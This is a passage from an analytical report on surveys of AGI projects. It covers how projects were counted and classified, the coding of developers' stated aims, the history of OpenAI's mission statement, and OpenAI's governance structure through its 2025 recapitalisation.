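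A single decision about what counts as one project can noticeably change the totals in the smaller categories. The three government projects were FLOWERS, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, and the last two both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Counting those two as one project would have reduced the government total to two. Goertzel led both SingularityNET and OpenCog, an open-source project whose technology SingularityNET used, and merging them would have reduced the nonprofit total from six to five. A few such decisions would have made little difference to the total of 39 private companies.

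### Why the two totals mislead

The rise from 45 to 72 could mean that many new projects had started or that the first survey had missed some. To find out which, Fitzgerald and colleagues used their wider set of sources to search again for projects active in 2017. They found 24 projects on the 2020 list that were already active in 2017 but absent from Baum's survey, as well as BasicAI, a small project that had since stopped. Adding these 25 to Baum's 45 gives 70 projects for 2017.

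Between 2017 and 2020, 13 of the 70 projects became inactive and 15 new ones appeared, leaving 72. On this comparison the field grew by two projects, or about 3 per cent. The other 25 projects in the apparent rise of 27 already existed in 2017.

Much of the increase from 45 projects in Baum's survey to 72 in the 2020 survey came from searching Crunchbase and GitHub. Of the 72 projects, 33 had been in Baum's survey and 39 were new. The team found 14 of the new projects through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub, one through a reader's suggestion and 13 through the kinds of source Baum had used. With only Baum's kinds of source, the 2020 survey would have listed 46 projects, one more than his.

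The comparison of 70 projects in 2017 with 72 in 2020 still has a smaller problem. The 2017 total includes 24 rediscovered projects, six of which were not publicly visible that year, but the 2020 total cannot include projects that were invisible in 2020. Without those six, the 2017 total is 64 and the growth is about 12 per cent. But some Crunchbase and GitHub entries from 2017 may have disappeared before the team looked, which would make the 2017 total too low and the growth too high. The researchers thought this unlikely because such pages tend to stay online after a project ends. The field probably grew by between 3 and 12 per cent in three years, at least among the projects that the researchers could find in English.

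The wider search also changed which types of institution appeared most often. The next table gives all three sets of figures. Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded Baum's 45 projects under the 2020 rules, so the stricter rule on partners does not explain the differences between columns.

| Type of institution | Baum's 45 projects from 2017, recoded | All 70 projects found for 2017 | The 72 projects of 2020 |
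|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Listed company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum of the rows | 48 | 73 | 76 |
| Projects with two types | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Baum's list for 2017 has 20 academic projects and 11 private companies. The second search brought the counts for that year to 21 academic projects and 32 private companies, so private companies were already ahead. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly suggest that private companies overtook universities between 2017 and 2020. The number of private companies rises by 28 from the first column to the last, but 21 of that increase comes from the fuller list for 2017.

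Crunchbase only partly explains the higher count of private companies. All 14 of the projects that the team found there were private companies, but so were 10 of the 14 new projects that came from neither Crunchbase nor GitHub. The team therefore also found mostly companies when it went back to the older kinds of source. Baum's total for private companies was too low even by his own methods, partly because some companies launched websites after he had finished.

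Of the 11 projects that the team found on GitHub, five were private companies. Most of the others had no institution and were typically the work of people who hosted them only on GitHub.

The same problem affects attributes other than institution type. The share of projects that had published open-source code was 46 per cent in both the fuller list for 2017 (32 of 70) and the 2020 list (33 of 72). In Baum's list it was 56 per cent (25 of 45), so comparing that list with 2020 could wrongly suggest that the field was becoming more secretive. The share was lower in the fuller list because the second search added more companies, which published code less often than universities did. In 2020, 11 of the 15 academic projects had open code, against 14 of the 39 in private companies.

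### What did change

The second and third columns of the table give a fairer picture of the three years. Projects in private companies rose by seven and those with no institution by three, while academic projects fell by six and government projects by one. These changes are modest, and some come from organisations that changed their legal form while continuing the same work. OpenAI was a nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a for-profit company and so gained a second type. Uber went public in 2019, which under the rules moves its laboratory from the private row to the listed row.

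The number of academic projects fell largely because of changes in individual researchers' careers. Of the 12 projects on Baum's list that had become inactive by 2020, eight had leaders at universities. Stuart Shapiro, who led the SNePS project in Buffalo, had retired. Itamar Arel had left the DeSTIN project at the University of Tennessee for industry, and Joscha Bach, who had led MicroPsi at Harvard, had gone to the AI Foundation. Pat Langley's Icarus project had ended, but he was still a professor, now at the University of Auckland. Claes Strannegård had dropped a project called Alice in Wonderland and was leading Animats, another academic AGI project.

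An academic project often depends on one professor and a few students, so it may end when the professor moves or retires. The fall in the number of academic projects is therefore weak evidence that universities had lost interest in AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected the number to keep falling, because senior academics close to retirement led some of the remaining projects. They also thought it notable that the number had fallen while interest in AI was growing generally.

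The researchers considered two explanations for the growth in private companies. One was "profit-R&D synergy", a possibility Baum had described earlier, in which long-term research on AGI also brings in money in the short term. Such a synergy would lead more companies to start AGI projects. The other was that investors and founders were taking more interest in AI of every kind, and AGI companies grew in number along with the rest. The researchers saw only hints of the synergy, and they could not distinguish between the two explanations because they had collected no figures on revenue or profit.

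The change also looks smaller when project size is considered. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 25 were in the smallest size class and 12 in the next smallest. The other two, Graphen and Sanctuary AI, were medium-sized, and only Graphen had been active in 2017. Baum had therefore missed many small projects but probably no large ones. The counts can show that private companies were common among AGI projects, but not how much of the research they did, because a company of three people counts the same as DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues cautioned that the trends they found might represent only a small part of all AGI research.

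The 2020 team still drew policy conclusions from the number of projects of each type. Baum had argued in 2017 that university review boards could be important in governing AGI research. The team thought that these boards now had a smaller but still significant role, and that corporate governance mattered more. The counts support this advice if policymakers want to reach as many projects as possible. If they want to reduce the danger from the most capable projects, it matters more which projects are largest. In 2020 the largest size class contained only four projects: Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. The first two were academic, DeepMind belonged to a listed company, and OpenAI was part nonprofit and part private company, although private companies made up more than half of all 72 projects.

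### A record of 2020

Searches up to October 2026 found no later survey that repeats the exercise, so GCRI's figures are best read as a record of the field between 2018 and 2020. The team was still collecting data when OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence did not yet exist. Both of the large academic projects have since ended, the Human Brain Project in 2023 and Blue Brain at the end of 2024. OpenAI has grown from a few hundred employees at most to several thousand.

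Anyone who repeats the survey for 2026 will find projects that were already running in 2020 but that the 2020 survey missed, because new search tools will uncover them and some companies that were working in private then will have published their founding dates. Fitzgerald and colleagues had the same problem with Baum's list. To measure growth since 2020, the new team would have to search again for projects active that year, and would probably find more than 72.

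## What aims do AGI projects state, and how can they be coded?

Company registers and university websites usually show a project's organisational form, but the public evidence of its aims is what its leaders and staff choose to say. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore coded stated aims and made no claim about private ones. They defined a stated goal as what a project wants to accomplish with its AGI, the goals it intends to program into the AGI, or both. They recorded both under one heading, although the two can differ. For example, a company might build AGI to make money and still program it to look after its users.

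### Six aims

The table gives the six aims and the number of projects that stated each. The 2017 figures are for the second survey's fuller list of 70 projects.

| Aim | What the AGI is for | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | Benefiting humanity as a whole, for instance by solving problems such as poverty and disease | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | Gaining knowledge, or the intellectual achievement of building AGI | 28 | 26 |
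| Transhumanist | Benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | Making money for its builders | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | Benefiting natural ecosystems | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | Benefiting nonhuman animals | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | The researchers found too little to decide | 17 | 18 |

In 2020, 19 of the 72 projects stated more than one aim, so the columns add up to more than the number of projects. Of the 54 projects that stated any aim that year, 38 (70 per cent) stated that they aimed to benefit humanity.

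Ecocentrism and concern for animal welfare were among the rarer aims, with three projects each. SingularityNET and Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions were in both groups, and each stated four aims in total. SingularityNET promised benefits "for all people, and for all life". Fairy Tale, run by a self-employed programmer who had registered a company in Dublin, wanted a good future for all sentient beings.

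In Baum's original list, recoded under the 2020 rules, 23 projects stated intellectualist aims and 19 stated humanitarian ones. By 2020, humanitarian aims led by 38 to 26. Like the rise of private companies, this reversal comes mostly from the wider search, since humanitarian aims already led by 33 to 28 on the fuller list for 2017.

Earlier writers on AGI had worried about two further aims, military advantage and the personal benefit of the builders. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no project that stated either. This is weak evidence that no project had them, since a project with such an aim would have good reason not to state it.

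### What counts as a statement

Only explicit statements by the project or its team counted, and leaders' statements carried the most weight. The surrounding context and statements by a parent organisation did not count.

This rule leaves out aims that many readers would infer. Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, had argued for "cosmism", the view that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole, perhaps by creating beings morally superior to humans. He had not done so on OpenCog's behalf, so the researchers coded the project's aims as unspecified. They also coded the aims of Omega, a Turkish project, as unspecified, although its founder had helped to start a Facebook group called Scientific Transhumanism.

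They did not always follow the rule. They coded Sigma, a cognitive architecture at the University of Southern California, as transhumanist, partly because its leader, Paul Rosenbloom, accepted in a 2013 interview that something might eventually supersede human beings. By their own account, he only hinted at transhumanist views. It is hard to see why his interview counted towards Sigma's aims when Goertzel's writing did not count towards OpenCog's.

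Parent companies were also treated inconsistently. Facebook and Microsoft were both founding partners of the Partnership on AI, a body with humanitarian goals. The entry for Facebook's CommAI cites this membership as evidence of a humanitarian aim. The entry for Maluuba, a Montréal company that Microsoft had bought, mentions Microsoft's membership but does not count it as evidence. CommAI would probably have been coded as humanitarian anyway, because its website described building agents that are useful to humans in daily life.

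The researchers made eight changes to how they coded projects' stated aims between the two surveys. Four reflected what the projects now said, two followed from new coding rules, and two corrected mistakes or oversights. The researchers called the coding of goals "especially interpretative" and advised readers to view these results more loosely than the others.

### Do companies and universities state different aims?

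In 2020, 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian aims, and 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist aims. Baum reported the same tendencies in 2017. The two tendencies differ in strength when each group is compared with the remaining projects.

| Group | Projects | Share stating the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate, humanitarian aim | 26 of 45 | 58 per cent |
| All others, humanitarian aim | 12 of 27 | 44 per cent |
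| Academic, intellectualist aim | 12 of 15 | 80 per cent |
| All others, intellectualist aim | 14 of 57 | 25 per cent |

Academic projects were about three times as likely as other projects to state an intellectualist aim, while companies were only somewhat more likely than other projects to mention benefiting humanity. At least five of the 15 academic projects also used humanitarian language, including AERA at Reykjavik University, which wanted to advance scientific understanding and apply the results to benefit humankind.

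Some of the difference probably comes from the kind of text each institution writes. ACT-R, Carnegie Mellon's theory of human thinking, was coded as intellectualist because the main description on its website covered only academic research and did not mention broader impacts. Academics usually describe their work that way, whatever they hope will come of it, because their readers are other researchers. A company writes for customers, recruits and investors, who may know little about cognitive architectures and want to know what the product will do for them. The figures can't separate a difference in motives from this difference in audience.

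### The missing profit motive

Only three of the 45 corporate projects stated profit as an aim, and the evidence for two of them is thin. GCRI defines this aim in terms of money for the builders, but both companies advertised gains for their customers. Curious AI, in Finland, promised immediate savings and new business opportunities, and Xephor Solutions, in Austria, wanted to help its customers become "innovation leaders". The third, the American company AGi3, had the long-term goal of developing and commercialising AGI.

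Other companies came just as close to receiving the code but did not get it. Graphen sold its systems to businesses as products, and New Sapience planned to license AGI to other firms. The researchers noticed the commercial tone in both cases but judged it not explicit enough.

The researchers required much less evidence to code an aim as humanitarian. Graphen received that code for wanting to "make an impact in real life!", and Prome for a blog post in which its founder wanted to push humanity forward. Olbrain, an Indian robotics company, received it for a forecast that robots would shape humanity's future, which is more a prediction than an aim. If the researchers had asked for as much evidence of benevolence as of greed, the humanitarian total would have been lower than 38, so the gap between 38 and three comes partly from an uneven standard.

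Fitzgerald and colleagues count three corporate projects that rejected profit outright: GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM. However, they class WILLIAM, a Ukrainian project, as a nonprofit in its own entry, so the corporate figure should be two. GoodAI said that building AGI was not about making money. Vicarious had incorporated as a flexible purpose corporation, a Californian form that lets directors pursue a stated purpose besides profit, reportedly so that it could put social benefit first. WILLIAM's founders thought that chasing short-term profit would get in the way of long-term research.

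Between the two positions are projects that treat profit as a means. SingularityNET wanted to spend its profits on using AI for global good, and GCRI did not code that as a profit aim. Anthropic's founders take a related view, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They believe that safety and social benefit go together with commercial success, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Under GCRI's precedent, this would not be coded as a profit aim either, though a company can sincerely hold such a view and still behave most of the time like one whose aim is profit.

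A project's organisational form supplies some of the information that its stated aims omit. A for-profit company has shareholders, most of whom expect a return, whether or not its website says so. Reading form and stated aims together is more informative than treating the count of three as a finding about motives. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that profit was probably a more common aim than their figure suggested. They also raised the possibility that some projects might recklessly pursue their own interests while presenting themselves as responsible, and suggested interviewing people inside the projects to learn more.

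### One phrase, several programmes

Even an explicit statement can fit more than one aim. DeepMind listed climate change among the problems it wanted AI to help with, which could reflect concern for people, ecosystems, or both. The researchers coded the aim as humanitarian because the company mentioned climate while writing about humanity's greatest challenges, but they conceded that an ecocentric motive was plausible. DeepMind also said that it used its technology for "widespread public benefit and scientific discovery". A coder could reasonably have added an intellectualist aim for the words "scientific discovery".

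A larger problem with the humanitarian category is that people who agree on benefiting humanity may want incompatible things. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that one project might mean economic prosperity and another freedom or happiness. Three of the projects they code as humanitarian differ more sharply. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, wanted robots that could do most economically valuable work on their own. Susaro, led by Richard Loosemore, wanted to advance human welfare "without making humans redundant". ORBAI, an American start-up, imagined an AGI that would make fair decisions and guide people towards justice, which, in its view, civilisation had failed to achieve unaided.

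Projects that say they act for humanity could also disagree about speed. GoodAI's mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity, but a developer who thought haste was the main danger would also say it was acting for humanity. The researchers saw a "modest consensus" on humanitarianism as a reason to hope that projects might compete less fiercely, but it gives little ground for that hope if the projects agree only on the phrase.

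### Coding eight current developers

Applying the same rules to the companies that now dominate the field shows where two careful coders would disagree. Suppose one coder, Ada, reads only a developer's main mission statement. A second coder, Ben, also reads legal documents and essays by and interviews with the project's leaders, as GCRI's rules allow. The table dates each statement because the companies often revise their wording.

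| Developer | Mission statement, in brief | Ada's code | Ben's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (June 2026) | Humanitarian | Humanitarian |
| Anthropic | Secure AI's benefits and mitigate its risks (October 2026) | Unspecified | Humanitarian |
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity (2025) | Humanitarian | Humanitarian, intellectualist |
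| Meta | Bring personal superintelligence to everyone (July 2025) | Humanitarian | Humanitarian |
| Microsoft | Build "humanist superintelligence" that serves people (November 2025) | Humanitarian | Humanitarian |
| xAI | Understand the true nature of the universe (July 2023) | Intellectualist | Intellectualist, humanitarian |
| Safe Superintelligence | Build a safe superintelligence (June 2024) | Unspecified | Humanitarian |
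| DeepSeek | Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity (2024) | Intellectualist | Intellectualist |

OpenAI is the easiest case to code. The mission on its *About* page, as of June 2026, matches GCRI's definition almost exactly. The company adds that it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome.

Anthropic's public wording is harder to code than its reputation suggests. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. The "Our mission" text at the foot of the page described the company as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks, but did not name anyone who would receive the benefits. Ada, who may not fill gaps from context, has to leave the aim unspecified. Ben finds humanity named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

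In its founding announcement, Safe Superintelligence said what it would build but very little about why. Ben therefore relies on its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who told an interviewer at the time that such a system should not harm humanity on a large scale and should then become a force for good. For xAI, he relies on Elon Musk's argument that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting. Ben takes his second code for Google DeepMind from its head, Demis Hassabis, who has often said that he wants AGI in order to understand the nature of reality.

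Coding Meta's aims depends on whether Mark Zuckerberg was speaking for the project or for its parent company. Both coders accept his letter because, although he is chief executive of the whole company, he created its superintelligence laboratory and set out its purpose himself. A stricter coder would reject the letter. Microsoft's statement is easier to code because it came from Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the superintelligence team. Microsoft's company-wide mission of empowering every person and organisation would not have counted.

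Ada and Ben agree about whether a developer has a humanitarian aim in five cases out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and social scientists usually correct for it with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Ada gives the humanitarian code to four of the eight and Ben gives it to seven. If each had assigned codes at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on a "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.875 and on a "no" with probability 0.5 × 0.125, so *p*ₑ = 0.5. So κ = (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Researchers usually want a κ of at least about 0.6 before they rely on a coding scheme.

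Eight developers are far too few for a firm estimate, and the two readers are invented, but the exercise does show why coders can disagree. Ada and Ben differ on this point because GCRI's rules specify whose statements count but not which documents a coder must read, and never because they interpret the same sentence differently. A new survey could prevent most of this disagreement by naming the documents in advance.

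Neither coder records profit for any of the eight, although every one of them is a company or part of one.

### Do newer aims need categories of their own?

Some of what developers now say, most prominently about safety, does not fit the six aims well. GCRI already recorded engagement on safety as a separate attribute, so a developer that promises to be careful needs no new aim. The case for a new aim is stronger when a developer gives reducing the danger as its reason for building AGI. Anthropic's leaders have argued for years that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This differs from wanting AGI for the diseases it might cure, and it would no longer be a reason to build AGI if competitors became equally careful. A "risk reduction" category could cover this aim, provided that coders required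 an explicit statement of it and did not apply the code just because a developer used the word "safe".

The case for a separate category is clearer for national advantage, because a benefit to one country is by definition not a benefit to humanity as a whole. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that it wanted American-led AI to prevail over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, although he put more weight on curiosity and contributing to the field.

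These remarks are hard to code even with a category for them. Amodei presented the democracies' lead as a step towards freedom and prosperity for everyone, which makes it a means, like SingularityNET's profits. OpenAI was asking a government for favourable policies and had reason to use terms the government liked. The best a survey can do may be to record the statement, its audience, and whether the speaker presents national advantage as an end or a means. That last distinction matters more than most for anyone using the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a team that wants its country to win will probably place little value on a foreign rival's success.

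The third candidate is superintelligence for each person. In his letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg wanted people to direct superintelligence towards their own goals, in contrast to the view, which he attributed to unnamed others in the industry, that it should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work. OpenAI now states a similar aim to Zuckerberg's. The first two of the five principles in its policy agenda of 3 June 2026 are "democratization", meaning resistance to the consolidation of power in a few hands, and "empowerment", meaning that AI should help everyone achieve their own goals (OpenAI, 2026). According to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), Sam Altman published a post a few days later, as the company announced plans to list its shares, arguing that AI should be widely distributed instead of controlled by a handful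 of companies or governments.

These statements by Meta and OpenAI mainly concern who should control AGI, whereas GCRI's categories concern who should benefit from it. One laboratory could want central control for the good of everyone, another could want every person to have their own system for the same reason, and both would be coded as humanitarian. Adding a second field for control would be simpler than adding a seventh aim, and would also separate some of the opposed programmes that now share the humanitarian code.

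### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI has stated its mission in more kinds of document, over a longer period, than most of its competitors. Its nonprofit must briefly describe its mission or most significant activities in a yearly return to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely about language models, collected and compared the entries for 2016 to 2024.

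| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Wanted, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; to help the world build safe AI; and to share its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the passage about belonging to a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
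| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; wrote that this "benefits" humanity, no longer that it was "most likely to"; undertook to develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world do so |
| 2022 | Added that the AI should benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

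All of these versions are humanitarian under GCRI's rules, so the coding would show no change over eight years in which OpenAI withdrew its promise of openness, took on the task of building AGI itself, and removed its declaration that it did not need to earn a return. That declaration stayed in the filings for 2019 to 2023, after OpenAI had set up its for-profit company. Although the declaration comes close to rejecting profit, Fitzgerald and colleagues did not name OpenAI among the projects that do so.

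The cut in 2024 drew the most attention. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, and that this had raised concerns that it would neglect safety in favour of earnings. The tax return confirms the removal, but the remaining sentence is nearly the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which stated the commitment to safety in the sentences that followed. In June 2026 the *About* page still paired the mission with a statement that the company was building "safe and beneficial AGI".

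So OpenAI may simply have brought its tax return into line with its Charter. The deletion is still informative, because the return is the one place where a public authority can use the wording. Willison points out that the IRS can refer to it when judging whether the nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. An official can check a promise to deploy safe AI much more easily than a promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity, at least until AGI exists.

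In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles as a successor to its 2018 Charter, and Euronews (2026) compared the two. Both give the same mission. In 2018 OpenAI wrote about building AGI safely and beneficially, and said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In 2026 it still undertook to build safe systems, but put more weight on society's part in understanding and adapting to each new level of capability. Euronews also found that AGI, the centre of the earlier document, had become one part of a broader AI business. A surveyor who used only the newer text might wonder whether to list OpenAI as an AGI project, though the mission sentence is enough to classify it as one.

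There is some evidence of what OpenAI's leaders privately thought about one of these changes. In March 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk, the company published early emails between its founders. In January 2016 Sutskever had written to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science so long as everyone benefited from the result. Musk agreed. Yet in its return for that year OpenAI told the IRS that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly "along the way". Its stated aim therefore differed from its private one well before the wording changed in 2018. Such evidence is rare, and these emails became public only because the founders fell out.

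### Slogans and charters

The word "charter" can refer to two kinds of document. OpenAI's Charter is a policy statement on a website, and the company can change it as it pleases. A corporate charter, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation, is a legal document that a company files with the state. Generally, the board must propose any amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. A public benefit corporation names its public benefit in its corporate charter.

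Fiduciary duties also differ in whether anyone can enforce them. A company's directors owe them to the corporation and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue when directors breach them. OpenAI used the legal term when it wrote that it owed a fiduciary duty to humanity, but it gave no one the power to enforce that duty.

Anthropic is a company, so it does not file a yearly mission statement with the IRS. A second post by Willison (2026) instead uses certificates of incorporation that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the stated benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed the ending to "the long-term benefit of humanity", which includes future generations more clearly but is less specific about the benefit.

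Anthropic's certificate of incorporation does not contain the word "safety", even though the company puts safety first in nearly everything it tells the public. It does contain "responsibly", which a court would find hard to apply. Critics who object that OpenAI cut "safely" from its tax return would have to object to the certificate too, which is the only Anthropic text that binds its directors. Anthropic's safety-first aim rests on other documents and on its arrangements for choosing directors.

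A developer that sells shares to the public must also describe itself in a registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Buyers can sue over false statements in that document that matter to investors. But American courts generally treat broad declarations of purpose as "puffery", or talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, so including a mission statement in the filing gives it little added legal force.

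## Is OpenAI a nonprofit, a company or both?

On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI finished reorganising, its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that it "remains a nonprofit" and that the nonprofit controls a for-profit business. Delaware's governor also called OpenAI a nonprofit that day, in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025). Yet the researchers work for a company, which also sells ChatGPT, and the nonprofit owned only about a quarter of that company.

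The question is confusing partly because "OpenAI" is the name of two organisations. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was founded in 2015 and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit was founded in 2019 and is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. To classify them, a surveyor has to ask what legal form each has, who appoints and removes the board, who holds the votes, who receives the surplus, and what duty the directors owe. All five answers favour the shareholders in an ordinary company, but since 2019 they have favoured different parties at OpenAI.

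| Question | From 2015 | From 2019 | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit corporation without shares | Nonprofit with a for-profit partnership, later a limited liability company, beneath it | Nonprofit Foundation with a public benefit corporation beneath it |
| Who appoints and removes the board? | The sitting directors | The sitting directors of the nonprofit, which manages the for-profit | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors; the Foundation, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders, can remove them |
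| Who holds the votes? | The directors | The nonprofit's directors; investors have none over the board | Shareholders on ordinary matters; the Foundation alone on appointing directors |
| Who receives the surplus? | Nobody | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | All shareholders in proportion, the Foundation among them |
| What duty do directors owe? | To the charitable mission | To the mission ahead of profit | To the mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance of mission and shareholders' interests |

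### A nonprofit without shareholders

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The certificate, which is included in OpenAI's California charity registration, set up a "non-stock corporation", so it had no shares, and sitting directors chose new directors. According to *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI staff, OpenAI's articles put its mission ahead of "the private gain of any person".

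In 2017 Sam Altman, one of the founders, said that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. Humanity cannot vote out a director, but under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) names "all of humanity" as OpenAI's beneficiaries. The attorney general's power mattered little for the first nine years but became very important in 2024.

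A surveyor could class this organisation in a minute. Its weakness was money, because OpenAI wanted far more computing power than donations would buy.

### Investors with a cap and no vote

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business while limited partners put in money and share the profits. The nonprofit owned the general partner, so investors and employees could make money from OpenAI without any say in who directed it.

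OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and said it expected lower caps for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap this high would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. An investor whose stake grew fiftyfold would do as well as an owner of ordinary shares.

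The for-profit later became a limited liability company, and its operating agreement put the mission first. Not For Private Gain pointed out in a 2025 letter to the attorneys general that the directors of a standard public benefit corporation have no duty to do the same. OpenAI's rules also let only a minority of its directors hold a financial stake, and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

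Microsoft became the largest investor, putting in more than $13 billion from 2019, and reportedly had a claim to roughly 49 per cent of the profits, according to The Decoder. The nonprofit reportedly held a stake of about 2 per cent in 2023, but it chose the management and had reserved AGI for itself, excluding it from Microsoft's licence.

### The five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its powers to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, held two of the board's six seats. The other four members, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

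The decision did not require any investor's approval, and Microsoft learned of it only just before the public did. Some investors considered suing, but their case would have been difficult because they had invested under a company agreement that ranked the mission above their returns.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also stood to gain from a share sale that OpenAI had been arranging at a high valuation. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers became directors. Altman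 returned to the board in March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

Formally, the nonprofit never lost control. Its directors chose their successors, as they always had, and Altman had to wait four months for a board seat. But they made that choice under the threat that almost all the staff would leave. The power to dismiss the chief executive gave the directors much less control than it appeared to, because the staff could leave together and a rich partner could supply them with computers.

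This is only one case, and the four directors may have weakened their own position. They gave the staff almost no explanation, so few employees had a reason to side with them. If they had set out their evidence on the first day, they might have kept enough people to hold out. The episode therefore doesn't show that nonprofit control was a sham, but it does suggest that a nonprofit that controls a company by appointing its managers still depends on people it cannot command, and that this dependence grows with the money those people stand to lose.

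### How the 2024 plan failed

Investors soon wanted more than capped returns. Those who put money into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if the company did not become an ordinary for-profit within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run and control the business by itself, while the nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

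Under that plan OpenAI would have been a company by all five tests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted. They supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI could not ignore them on this question as an ordinary company could have. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had begun a review on 9 October 2024, and she hired an investment bank to judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited its talks with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders.

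The reorganisation, which OpenAI calls a recapitalisation, took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares at closing, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Any new shares issued since then would have reduced these percentages. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

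The caps disappeared. In the Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign called the outcome a loss for the public unless the new stake and warrant were worth as much as the old claims. A simplified calculation shows what that depends on. Let *T* be the value of the company at which everyone with a cap has reached it. Suppose that the nonprofit used to be entitled to 2 per cent of the value up to *T* and to everything above it, and is now entitled to 26 per cent of the whole. If the company is worth *V*, and *V* is more than *T*, the two arrangements pay the same when

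0.02*T* + (*V* − *T*) = 0.26*V*

which gives *V* ≈ 1.32*T*. Below that value the nonprofit is better off with the 2025 terms. If the company were worth three times *T*, the old terms would have paid it 2.02*T* and the new ones only 0.78*T*. The warrant narrows this gap by an amount that nobody outside can work out, because OpenAI has published neither the warrant's full terms nor the details of the caps. In other words, the nonprofit gave up most of the winnings from an extraordinary success in exchange for much more money in every lesser outcome. It can also start spending sooner.

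### How a quarter of the shares can control a board

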